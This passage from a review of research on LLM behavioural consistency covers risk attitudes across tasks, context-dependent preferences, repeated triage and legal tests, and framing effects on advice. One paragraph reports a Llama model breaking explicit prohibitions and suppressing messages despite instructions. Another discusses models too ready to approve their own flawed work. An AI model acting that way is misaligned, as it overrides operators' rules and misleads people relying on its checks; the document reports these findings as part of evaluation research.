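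A questionnaire is better at showing whether a persona instruction has registered than at predicting behaviour. If a developer writes a lively, outgoing companion and the model's extraversion score stays low, something is wrong with the prompt or the software that delivers it. A high score is much weaker evidence that the persona is working, because a model can report the assigned character perfectly at turn 18 of a conversation while observers see less of it. A high score also doesn't show how the companion will respond to a user who is grieving, angry or looking for agreement with a bad plan.

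Anyone using self-reports should ask about the specific behaviour, shuffle and reword the questions, and ask them in a separate conversation from the task. They would then have to check the answers against the model's behaviour, because the two were related as expected for some models and tasks, but for others the relationship was absent or reversed. Once they have those behavioural results, they hardly need the questionnaire. It could still be an easy check to repeat after an update, but these studies compared answers and behaviour within fixed versions of the models, so they give no evidence that a change in one would signal a change in the other.

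## Experiments comparing behaviour across settings

Experiments can record what a model does instead of what it reports about itself. Researchers can take the same measurement in several settings to check whether a tendency seen in one predicts behaviour in another. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this, although their figures for rank stability are much closer than their conclusions. Sun and colleagues conclude that most models keep the same relative attitude to risk from task to task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* concludes that a model's preferences are well defined only in the context where they were measured.

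### Separating perceived risk from the decision

Sun and colleagues gave the same three tasks to six models and 100 people, and collected a risk rating from 0 to 100 alongside each decision. They used the ratings to tell whether a model that sends a sick patient home failed to detect the danger, or detected it and sent the patient home anyway. Only the second case reflects the model's attitude to risk.

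In the drone task, the model steered a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind, then rated how dangerous the flight had been. In the triage task, it monitored a simulated patient's changing vital signs, scored the patient's risk and assigned one of five urgency levels. In the investment task, it received the recent prices of three assets, scored the market's risk and divided its money among the assets. The researchers sorted all decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). Each model did 100 trials per task.

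For each model and task, they then fitted a curve linking perceived risk to the decision, using ordered logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that fall into ordered categories:

log[ P(Y ≤ k | x) / P(Y > k | x) ] = θₖ − βx

Here Y is the decision category, x is perceived risk divided by 100, and the four values θₖ set the boundaries between categories. The slope β is the model's *risk sensitivity*. It was negative for every model in every task, which means that decisions became more cautious as perceived risk rose. The fitted probabilities also give an expected decision at each level of risk, E(x) = Σₖ k·P(Y = k | x). The area under that curve is the model's *risk attitude*:

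risk attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

This is the average expected decision over the whole range of perceived risk, so it lies between 1 and 5, and a lower value means more caution.

A simplified example shows how the two measures differ. If E(x) were a straight line falling from 4 to 2, the area would be 3. A line falling from 5 to 1 would have the same area, but that model would react twice as strongly to risk. A line falling from 3 to 1 would be as steep as the first but have an area of 2, so that model would be more cautious than the first at every level of perceived risk. One weakness of the area is that it counts all levels of risk equally, including any that a model rarely reported, where the curve is mostly extrapolation.

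The models differed greatly in how consistently they responded when the researchers repeated the same conditions. The standard deviation of Claude Sonnet 4.5's risk ratings averaged 0.2% of their mean, compared with 16.1% for Grok 4. Grok 4 was also the least consistent in its decisions overall, but its consistency varied by task. It made its usual decision 66% of the time in triage and 97% of the time in investment. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with 100% in triage and 70% in investment. For both models, consistency on one of these tasks was a poor guide to consistency on the other.

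### The order of the models in three tasks

Sun and colleagues base their main claim on the models' order from most cautious (1) to boldest (6).

| Model | Drone | Triage | Investment | Rank total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

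They report Kendall's W only without Grok 4, but these ranks give the figure for all six models. The rank totals have a mean of 10.5, and their squared differences from it add up to 97.5. With three tasks and six models,

W = (12 × 97.5) / (3² × (6³ − 6)) = 1170 / 1890 ≈ 0.62

This corresponds to an average rank correlation of (3 × 0.62 − 1) / 2, or about 0.43. The usual approximate significance test gives a p-value of about 0.10 for all six models. The same test reproduces the published p-value of 0.017 for the five models.

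A hospital that used the drone results to pick the more cautious of two models for triage would choose correctly for 10 of the 15 possible pairs, while guessing would get 7 or 8 right. All five mistakes involve Grok 4. Using the investment results instead, the hospital would choose correctly for all 15 pairs.

The agreement among the other five models is very unlikely to be luck. If all three orders were random, the chance that a given set of five models would come out in the same order each time would be (1/120)², or 1 in 14,400. Because any one of the six models could have been dropped, the chance rises to at most 1 in 2,400. But nobody could have known beforehand which model would be the exception, and the other five models' consistency doesn't help someone who relies on Grok 4. Dropping any model other than Grok 4 would lower the average correlation to 0.33.

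The drone task may also be at fault. Its decision score treats moves up and down the grid as cautious corrections for the wind, and moves towards the goal as bold. But the simulated wind pushes the drone left or right, and the start and goal are in the same row, so moving up or down doesn't counteract the wind and may mostly reflect steering round walls. The model also rates the danger after reviewing its own flight, including any collisions, so its decisions can affect the rating that is supposed to explain them. Leaving out the drone task instead of Grok 4 would also give a W of 1.00, for all six models on the two remaining tasks. Either exclusion is made after the results are known, so a better test would use new tasks chosen in advance.

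The researchers report that the models' ranking by risk sensitivity changed across tasks. A test in one task can therefore suggest which model is more cautious overall, but it is a poor guide to how sharply a model will react when a case becomes more serious.

Sun and colleagues also found that the models' risk attitudes covered a narrow part of the human range, and suggested that post-training pulls models towards an average. That may be true, but six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people even if both came from the same population. People also had at most 15 minutes per task, and if they completed fewer trials than the models, their curves would be noisier, making people look more different from one another than they are.

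### Tone in five kinds of writing

The rank stability figures in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* come from an exploratory experiment on writing. Nine models wrote about 100 topics, such as law and medicine, in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script and a neutral version. Software scored all 22,500 texts on six emotions and the Big Five personality traits, and the researchers compared each score with the score of a fixed reference text on the same topic. These scores describe how the writing comes across, whereas Sun and colleagues measured decisions.

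The order of the models varied across contexts for every trait, though only slightly for surprise (W = 0.90). On average, differences between models accounted for 40% of the variance in scores and differences between contexts for another 40%. The remaining 19.8% was interaction, meaning that the same context affected models differently.

If every model sounds more joyful in a video script, a developer who knows this can allow for it. An interaction between model and context is harder to allow for, because the developer has to test that particular model in that context. Context accounted for 72% of the variance in fear and the choice of model for only 9%, so the models' ranking on fear depended on small differences and changed easily.

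The table compares the two studies after converting each W to an average rank correlation. It also gives the average W for unrelated rankings, which is 1 divided by the number of settings.

| Measurement | Models | Settings | W | W by chance | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude, all models | 6 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Risk attitude, without Grok 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
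| Writing traits, mean of 11 | 9 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Fear | 9 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Surprise | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

With every model included, the average correlation is lower in the study that reports stable risk attitudes than in the study that reports unstable writing traits. This doesn't show that risk attitude is less stable, because the risk study has so few models and tasks that leaving out one model raises its average from 0.43 to 1.00. The writing average depends less on any single model, but the correlations for the 11 traits range from 0.20 to 0.88, and the traits aren't independent tests because the scores all come from the same texts. The 0.43 for risk attitude falls within that range, below eight of the 11 writing traits.

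The differences in writing were also small, with a median gap of 0.3 percentage points between a model's score and the reference text, and a largest gap of 8. Two models with scores that close can swap places in a ranking, and a reader might not notice the difference. The researchers warn that the result shows noisy rankings more than dramatic changes in behaviour. Two of the nine models were base versions without post-training, which few people use as assistants.

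### Choices in the same five contexts

The main experiments in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* are stronger evidence that context matters. Five models made over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, and could reason in the assigned format before choosing. In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Changing the context significantly changed a model's choices in 37% of 300 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also tested two smaller changes, rewording the question and adjusting the temperature. Context had a significant effect in 37% of that model's comparisons and rewording in 10%. Temperature had one in 5%, about the rate expected by chance. A developer who tests a model only by rewording the question could therefore miss most of the variation that users will see.

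Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, although its predecessor had been the steadiest model in Sun and colleagues' repeated trials. A model can give almost the same answer every time in one setting and just as reliably give a different answer in another. Some of Claude's apparent sensitivity may be statistical, since a real shift is easier to detect when a model's answers vary less at random.

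Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured poorer countries more in the video script and richer ones more in the neutral version. The neutral version, which resembles how many evaluations phrase their questions, was therefore also a context that affected the answers.

In the second experiment, models chose between 50 outcomes involving money, human lives, animals, AI systems and world events. The researchers fitted a utility score to each outcome, with higher scores for outcomes the model chose more often. The ranking of outcomes was very similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which the models implicitly traded one outcome for another also changed. For the typical pair, the ratio of utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another, and the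 implied value of a life in money nearly doubled.

The figure of 2.47 probably overstates the effect of context, because it compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest, and noise alone would push that ratio above 1. The typical shift between two contexts was 1.55. The checks on rewording and temperature covered only the country questions. Still, a modest change in exchange rates can matter when a model weighs two things a user cares about.

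Other experiments find that the setting shifts choices, sometimes in the same direction for every model. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium product and a cheaper one. All of them picked the premium product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than as practical, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so. Calling the purchase a special treat raised premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card raised them by 36%. Federal Reserve researchers Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models prefer equal splits in simple games about dividing money, but that reframing the game, for example by hiding its social context, changes their choices.

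Some weaknesses recur across tasks. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes a Llama model that broke explicit prohibitions in a simulated village 42% of the time. The researchers then wrote a new inbox-sorting task and fixed their predictions before running it. In one condition, the models were told never to let a message's topic affect how they handled it. The Llama model still suppressed about 20% of the prominent messages on the target topic, while the other five models stayed below 6%. The researchers' prediction for that condition failed only because of the Llama model, and its rule-breaking in the village would have been a useful warning.

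### Default priorities and stated ones

An operator can also change a model's attitude to risk by instruction. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models for the probability that a patient in a written case needed emergency care, and asked for a recommendation in a separate query. Suppose missing an emergency costs r times as much as an unnecessary referral, and p is the probability of an emergency. Referring the patient is worthwhile when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which means when

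p > 1 / (1 + r)

If both errors are equally bad, the model should refer at probabilities above 50%. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to about 9%. The researchers could estimate the r that best explained a model's behaviour by comparing its probabilities with its recommendations. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues) describes the same approach for high-stakes decisions more generally.

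When the prompt gave no priorities, the implied r varied widely between models. Changing how much a single model reasoned also changed its implied r, so a measurement at one reasoning setting may not hold at another, even on the same cases. When the prompt stated a value of r, capable models from OpenAI and DeepSeek followed it closely. Claude models shifted in the right direction, but too little, and some smaller models with reasoning turned off hardly shifted at all.

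This complicates Sun and colleagues' description of risk attitude as an intrinsic property of a model, because one sentence in a system prompt can override even a stable default. For a clinic, stating its priority and checking that the model follows it is safer than looking for a model whose default already matches that priority.

### Whether preferences predict later behaviour

Researchers can also use a model's choices between pairs of outcomes to rank its preferences in detail, which might help forecast what it will do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted each model's ranking of outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting particular policies. The rankings were coherent and correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used to fit them.

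The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if their entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the pairs of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

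| What the prompts compared | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit call for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The other comparisons show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could tell, so the result rules out an effect anywhere near as large as that of a plain instruction, though not one of a few percentage points. The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the promised outcomes altogether. They seem to have responded to obvious harm but not to the finer distinctions in their own rankings.

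Preferences do better at predicting some other behaviours. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines much the same question. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a multi-step task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Recommending a charity, refusing a request and carrying on with a task are all choices, much like those used to measure preferences. The quality of an essay comes from many small steps, which may be why preferences didn't affect it. This is a conjecture, but it fits all three results.

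Predicting one kind of choice from another is still unreliable. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, where a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the errors varied by game and model. The question format may partly explain these errors. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue that studies comparing the values models endorse with the choices they make rely too heavily on forcing a choice between two options.

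### What carries over to a new setting

The direction of a strong effect is the safest result to generalise to a new task or format. A model that becomes more cautious as perceived risk rises will probably do so in a new task, and one that strongly prefers saving a life to receiving money will probably still prefer it in a different format. A model's caution relative to its rivals generalises less reliably. It is a reasonable basis for a shortlist, particularly when results on the two tasks are as closely related as they were for triage and investment, but the chosen model still needs its own test, as Grok 4 shows.

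Evaluators have to test a model in the setting where people will use it, with the same system prompt, reasoning setting and output format, to measure when it changes its recommendation, how it handles close trade-offs and how consistent it is from run to run. These often matter most to someone taking advice, since a model that correctly rates symptoms as more urgent as they get worse can still send a patient to hospital too late.

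The evidence on companionship is weaker because the closest measurements are emotion scores for single pieces of writing. Context accounted for 71% of the variance in those texts' joy scores, and the choice of model for only 9%. Someone who likes a model's cheerful manner in one app therefore has little reason to expect it to be as cheerful in another.

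## Repeated and reworded tests of medical, legal and financial advice

Someone who asks a model whether their symptoms need a hospital usually asks once. Researchers can test how much the answer depended on chance by submitting the identical case many times, or by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the advice, such as the patient's race or whether odds are given as a success rate or a failure rate.

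Tests that alter a case are harder to interpret than tests that repeat it, because the model's answer might have changed even if the case hadn't. Suppose the answers differ 7% of the time when the same prompt is run twice, and 34% of the time when a detail of the case is changed. Only the difference, about 27 percentage points, is evidence that the detail matters. A study that runs each version once can still detect an effect by averaging over many cases, but it can't show whether the detail or chance changed the advice in a particular case.

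### Fifty patients, ten runs each

In telephone triage, a nurse decides from a short note whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or care at home. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (*ALLMTS*, 2026) gave 50 invented notes of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ten times each and compared its answers with reference answers on a five-level urgency scale.

The researchers tested four ways of using the model. In the first three, it worked alone, searched the web first, or read the full text of the nursing guideline that best fitted the complaint. In the fourth, their own system called ALLMTS, the model picked one of 314 guidelines and answered its yes-or-no questions. Ordinary software, not the model, then set the level of urgency by taking the level attached to the most urgent question answered "yes". The flip rate in this study is the share of the 50 scenarios in which the ten runs didn't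 all give the same level.

| Method | Accuracy | Flip rate | Right in all ten runs | Wrong in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.8% | 20% | 28 | 12 |
| Web search | 70.6% | 26% | 28 | 9 |
| Guideline text | 91.8% | 12% | 43 | 1 |
| ALLMTS | 96.6% | 6% | 47 | 0 |

Web search made the model slightly more accurate but less consistent, probably because each search can return different pages and so change the model's context. A flip rate over ten runs makes the model sound less consistent than a caller would find it. With web search, the model gave its most common answer for a case in an average of 92% of runs. By a rough calculation, two callers with the same note would get different levels about 12% of the time.

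Instability explains only part of the error. When the model worked alone, its answer never changed in 40 of the scenarios, and in 12 of those it was wrong every time, so a caller who asked again to check would have received the same wrong answer. Most of the model's errors sent patients to more urgent care than the reference answer required.

However, the comparison favours ALLMTS. The publisher of the guidelines wrote the scenarios, each to test one question in one guideline, and the researchers' company was the publisher's software development partner. Answers counted as wrong if they departed from the guidelines, which the model was not given when tested on its own. ALLMTS got only 41% and 58% right on two older sets of cases from other researchers. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked details the guidelines need, and much of what people type into a chatbot probably lacks them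 too.

A busy emergency department may need to put patients in order instead of giving each one a level. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had models compare people two at a time, and counted loops in which a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A. Their coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T / Tₘₐₓ

where T is the number of loops and Tₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. Five patients allow at most five loops, so a single loop gives 0.8. The researchers separately measured how similar the final rankings were from run to run. For both emergency patients and people seeking homelessness services, the Llama model contradicted itself least within a run, but the Qwen model's rankings were the most similar between runs. A ranking without contradictions is therefore no guarantee that the next run will produce the same one.

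### Responsibility and scarce treatment

Triage guidelines give correct answers to compare models against, but some medical choices have no such standard. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) told models about two patients who need the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney. One had smoked, drunk heavily or done something else that may have contributed to the illness. Models rated on a five-point scale whether that patient was responsible for the behaviour, for the illness and for losing the treatment, and then decided who should get it. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They ran each configuration in ten separate sessions per condition.

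The study measured repeatability by how often a model gave its own most common answer. Individual models varied little, often giving that answer in a majority of trials. But a majority is a loose standard. If a model gives its usual rating 60% of the time, two sessions will produce different ratings at least 48% of the time. Those differences may be small, since the measure counts a one-point change the same as a complete reversal. The models were also answering as simulated study participants rather than advising a hospital.

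Hosseini and colleagues found that the models as a group held patients responsible for harmful behaviour about as much as people did, with an average of 4.43 against 4.42. When choosing who should get treatment, most people chose the less culpable patient, while the models mostly chose to allocate it at random. This happened in several medical settings, and turning on reasoning, if anything, strengthened the models' preference for random allocation.

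### Legal questions on which judges disagreed

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from US federal appeals in which one of three judges dissented. Each question gives the facts, then one paragraph with the best arguments for each side, and asks which party should win. They changed the names so that models couldn't easily recognise the cases, and put every question to three models 20 times at temperature zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

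By this definition, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 43.0% and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that runs only at temperature 1, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

This definition of instability is strict. If a model favours one side of a question 95% of the time, the question has a 64% chance of counting as unstable over 20 runs, but the model has only a 9.5% chance of giving different answers in two runs. GPT-4o and Gemini heavily favoured one side on many of their unstable questions. The instability percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the triage flip rates, which cover ten runs and five possible answers.

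Most of the instability seems to be specific to each model. If the closeness of the cases were the main cause, the same questions should have produced unstable answers from all three models. Only 24 questions did, compared with about 11.5 expected by chance, and the correlations between the models' stability scores were all below 0.2. This evidence is somewhat limited because every question was close and the study had no easy ones for comparison. Close cases might still be expected to produce divided answers, since they divided the judges too. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave each argument.

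A client who asks once would get a well-argued analysis for one side, with no sign that another run might have favoured the other. It is less clear how often this happens with ordinary legal questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that predicting the winner requires a model to account for every issue in a case, a broader task than interpreting a particular phrase. The models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested also date from 2024, so the percentages they found are a poor estimate for a current assistant reading a lease.

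### ChatGPT Health and its critics

The best-known test that alters details examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) used 30 medical scenarios, each written once with objective data such as laboratory results and once without. The researchers made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender and by adding or omitting a remark that might bias the judgement (an *anchor*) and an obstacle to getting care. They ran each of the 960 prompts once, in a new conversation.

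The main measure was *under-triage*, the share of responses less urgent than the level doctors had agreed on, rather than a flip rate. It was 52% in clear emergencies (33 of 64 responses), but all 64 responses came from two scenarios. The service under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In a supplementary set of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it under-triaged none of 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives a rate of 17%. The 52% is good evidence of a problem with one or two developing emergencies, but a poor estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general.

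Changing race or gender made no statistically significant difference to under-triage. The rates were 14.3% and 17.0% in each comparison, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so a large effect remains possible. The anchor did affect recommendations in cases where doctors accepted either of two neighbouring triage levels. Recommendations shifted in 13.3% of responses with the anchor and 3.3% without it.

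The most striking change occurred in a scenario about suicidal thoughts, where a crisis message appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory values and vital signs but in none of the 16 that included them. Repeating only one version would not have revealed this difference, because the behaviour within each version was completely consistent.

Critics have focused on the prompts' answer format, which required a single letter from A to D even if the service would normally have asked a question first. C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and D meant going to the emergency department now, with no option for "later today". One asthma response included the explanation "this is unstable and needs prompt treatment" but gave the letter C. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests contributes to the failures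 they find.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on the same clinical text, changing only the answer format. Compared with free text, multiple choice lowered the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model but raised that of a 12-billion-parameter model and a Qwen model. Shuffling which letter stood for which answer restored the smallest model's accuracy to its free-text level. This is good evidence that the letters, rather than a lack of medical knowledge, caused that model's extra errors. But because multiple choice helped other models, we can't assume that ChatGPT Health would have done better in free text.

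Yamin and colleagues, who used the same cases, offer another explanation, that the prompts didn't specify how bad a missed emergency would be. They tested GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, and stronger models. In 95 to 99% of random pairs of one emergency and one non-emergency, the models gave the emergency a higher probability of needing urgent care. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, it caught about 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

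ChatGPT Health's reluctance to refer people doesn't explain all of its failures. Even accounting for that reluctance, it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed. Yamin and colleagues couldn't rerun the service, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't published the service's instructions. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continually updates the model.

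Together, the replies make it less likely that the service simply lacked medical knowledge. They don't show that its advice was safe, because a wrong priority can delay treatment just as a wrong diagnosis can. It is still unknown how often people who describe these symptoms in their own words would get the same advice.

### Chances of success and chances of failure

A treatment with a 60% chance of success has a 40% chance of failure, so the advice should be the same whichever figure a person mentions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this with 240 invented decisions, 60 each in healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. They gave each decision a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome and described each chance as a gain, as a loss and neutrally, which made 2,880 prompts. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic,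 Google and Alibaba answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

The gain and loss versions got different answers in 32.4% of cases overall. This share, the equivalent of a flip rate, ranged from 21.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Answers switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. Most changes were towards caution under the loss wording, with "uncertain" becoming "no" in 60% of the changes and "yes" becoming "uncertain" in another 32%. Someone deciding on an investment would therefore rarely get opposite advice, but might be told "don't" instead of "it depends".

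Chance explains only a small part of the disagreement between gain and loss versions. The researchers rewrote 32 of the decisions in conversational language and ran every prompt three times on three of the models. Two runs of the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3%. The effect therefore persists after rewording, but its size in a given model may change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the full test (22.8% against 32.6%) but more often in the conversational one (32.0% against 14.1%). The conversational test used far fewer decisions, so part of this reversal could be due to which ones it included.

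The wording affected the explanation a model gave as well as the label it chose. Three people compared 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced them. On a five-point scale, their average rating of how risky the action sounded rose from 3.24 with the gain wording to 3.51 with the loss wording. Their average rating of how firmly the reply directed the user rose from 3.23 to 3.55. How certain the replies sounded didn't change significantly. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, and a shift of about 0.3 points is small.

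Most of the scenarios had no single correct answer, because the right choice depends on what a person values. So the study can show that two answers are inconsistent, but not which was better advice.

### Whether a steady answer is more likely to be right

People might reasonably trust an answer more if a model gives it every time. We can check whether that trust is justified using the triage counts, which show how often the answer was right when all ten runs agreed and when they didn't.

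| Method | Accuracy when all ten runs agreed | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70% | 49% |
| Web search | 76% | 56% |
| Guideline text | 98% | 48% |
| ALLMTS | 100% | 43% |

Disagreement was a useful warning for every method, since about half the answers in those cases were wrong. Agreement was a strong sign of correctness only in the two methods that had the right guideline. For the model alone, it raised the chance of a correct answer only from 66% to 70%. The figures in the right-hand column come from between 3 and 13 scenarios, so the differences among them mean little.

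The legal questions suggest that consistency is also a poor way to choose between models. Claude 3.5 was unstable about a quarter as often as GPT-4o, but it agreed with the courts 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o. All three models agreed with each other at least 70% of the time, much more often than they agreed with the courts, so a second opinion from another model could make a user more confident without making the answer more reliable.

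Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) report in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that more consistent models can be worse. They measured a different kind of consistency, whether a model accepts its own work. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to answer the new question. They ran tests like this on ten models and 491 concepts. They then measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a separate collection that doctors had confirmed.

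Models that were more consistent repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, an increase of 0.2 went with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The relationship was statistically significant (p = 0.036) but is based on only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66).

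Another explanation is that some models say yes too readily. Such a model would approve its own work, which would make it look consistent, and might also overlook what is missing from medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate consistency from this tendency. The relationship also became much weaker when they removed one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. The study is therefore a good reason not to rely on a model to check its own advice, but weak evidence that making a model more consistent would make it less accurate.

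### Remedies and what they cost

**Explicit guidelines** produced the best results. In the ten-run test, giving the model the guideline text reduced the flip rate from 20% to 12% and raised accuracy from 66% to 92%. Having the model answer the guideline's questions one by one, as ALLMTS does, reduced the flip rate to 6% and recorded which answer determined the recommendation. On the full set of 566 scenarios, with 14 possible recommendations, ALLMTS was 95% accurate, compared with 90% for the guideline text and 47% for the model alone.

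Someone has to write, update and license the guidelines, and the system depends on getting the right details. ALLMTS treats any symptom that the note doesn't mention as absent. That suits a nurse's careful note, but could be dangerous when a frightened person leaves something out. An error in the guideline would also affect every patient it applies to.

**Majority voting** means running the same prompt several times and taking the most common answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite earlier work in which this improved performance. Voting returns a model's usual answer more often than a single run does, even when that answer is wrong. For example, if a model choosing between two answers gives one of them with probability 0.9, and the runs are independent, that answer wins a majority of five runs 99.1% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

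Janiszewski and colleagues didn't test voting across repeated runs, but by their counts it could have raised accuracy from 66% to 76% at most. It couldn't have corrected the 12 scenarios that the model alone always got wrong, and the answers varied in only ten others. About half of the runs in those ten were right, so the actual gain would probably have been close to zero. Five runs also cost about five times as much as one. Repeated runs may be more useful for finding the cases in which the answers disagree, so that those can be sent to a person.

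**Rewriting the question** can remove a difference in wording before the prompt reaches the model. When Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities in every prompt, the share of cases in which the gain and loss versions got different answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary run-to-run variation. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself reduced the share only to 22.8%. Rewriting takes little effort, but it works by making the two prompts nearly identical, so someone has to anticipate each kind of difference. It wouldn't help with an anchor or irrelevant laboratory results.

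A prompt can also standardise the reasoning. As described earlier, Lee and Park's instruction to separate facts, assumptions and emotional signals greatly reduced how often decisions flipped. It also made repeated answers more similar. In a further comparison, they attributed about 45% of that gain in similarity to having any structure and about 55% to these particular categories.

Models can be trained to give more consistent advice. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) grouped prompts that should get the same advice, such as a request for university recommendations from "a boy" and the same request from "a girl". Their method scores several replies, compares each with the others in its group and trains the model to make the better-scoring ones more likely. Replies score higher when they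 are informative and their information content is similar across the group. After this training, a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters varied less in its recommendations about jobs and investments.

The scores are based on entropy, which measures how varied or unpredictable a text is, but a user would want to know which options it recommends. Two replies could have the same entropy even if one suggested nursing and the other engineering. Results from such a small model are also weak evidence about the assistants that most people use.

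Training can also remove differences between answers that should remain. Prabhune and colleagues note that medical advice should depend on age, other illnesses and pregnancy, so someone has to decide which prompts are equivalent. Their method rewards agreement between answers without checking whether they are correct, so it could teach a model to give the same bad recommendation however people ask. A user who rephrased the question to check the answer would then have no warning that it was wrong.

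## Studies of people who act on a model's advice

Inconsistent advice does little harm if people ignore it, or if they notice the problem and check elsewhere. To find out what people do, researchers can randomly assign them to see different answers and compare their decisions. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' decisions must come from the answers.

### Contradictory answers about the trolley problem

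For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied the wording and started a new conversation each time. Some answers were for the sacrifice and others against it, and they kept three of each.

A week later, each participant saw one of these answers and one of two dilemmas. In the "switch" dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger onto the track. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

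In both dilemmas, participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read an argument for it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference.

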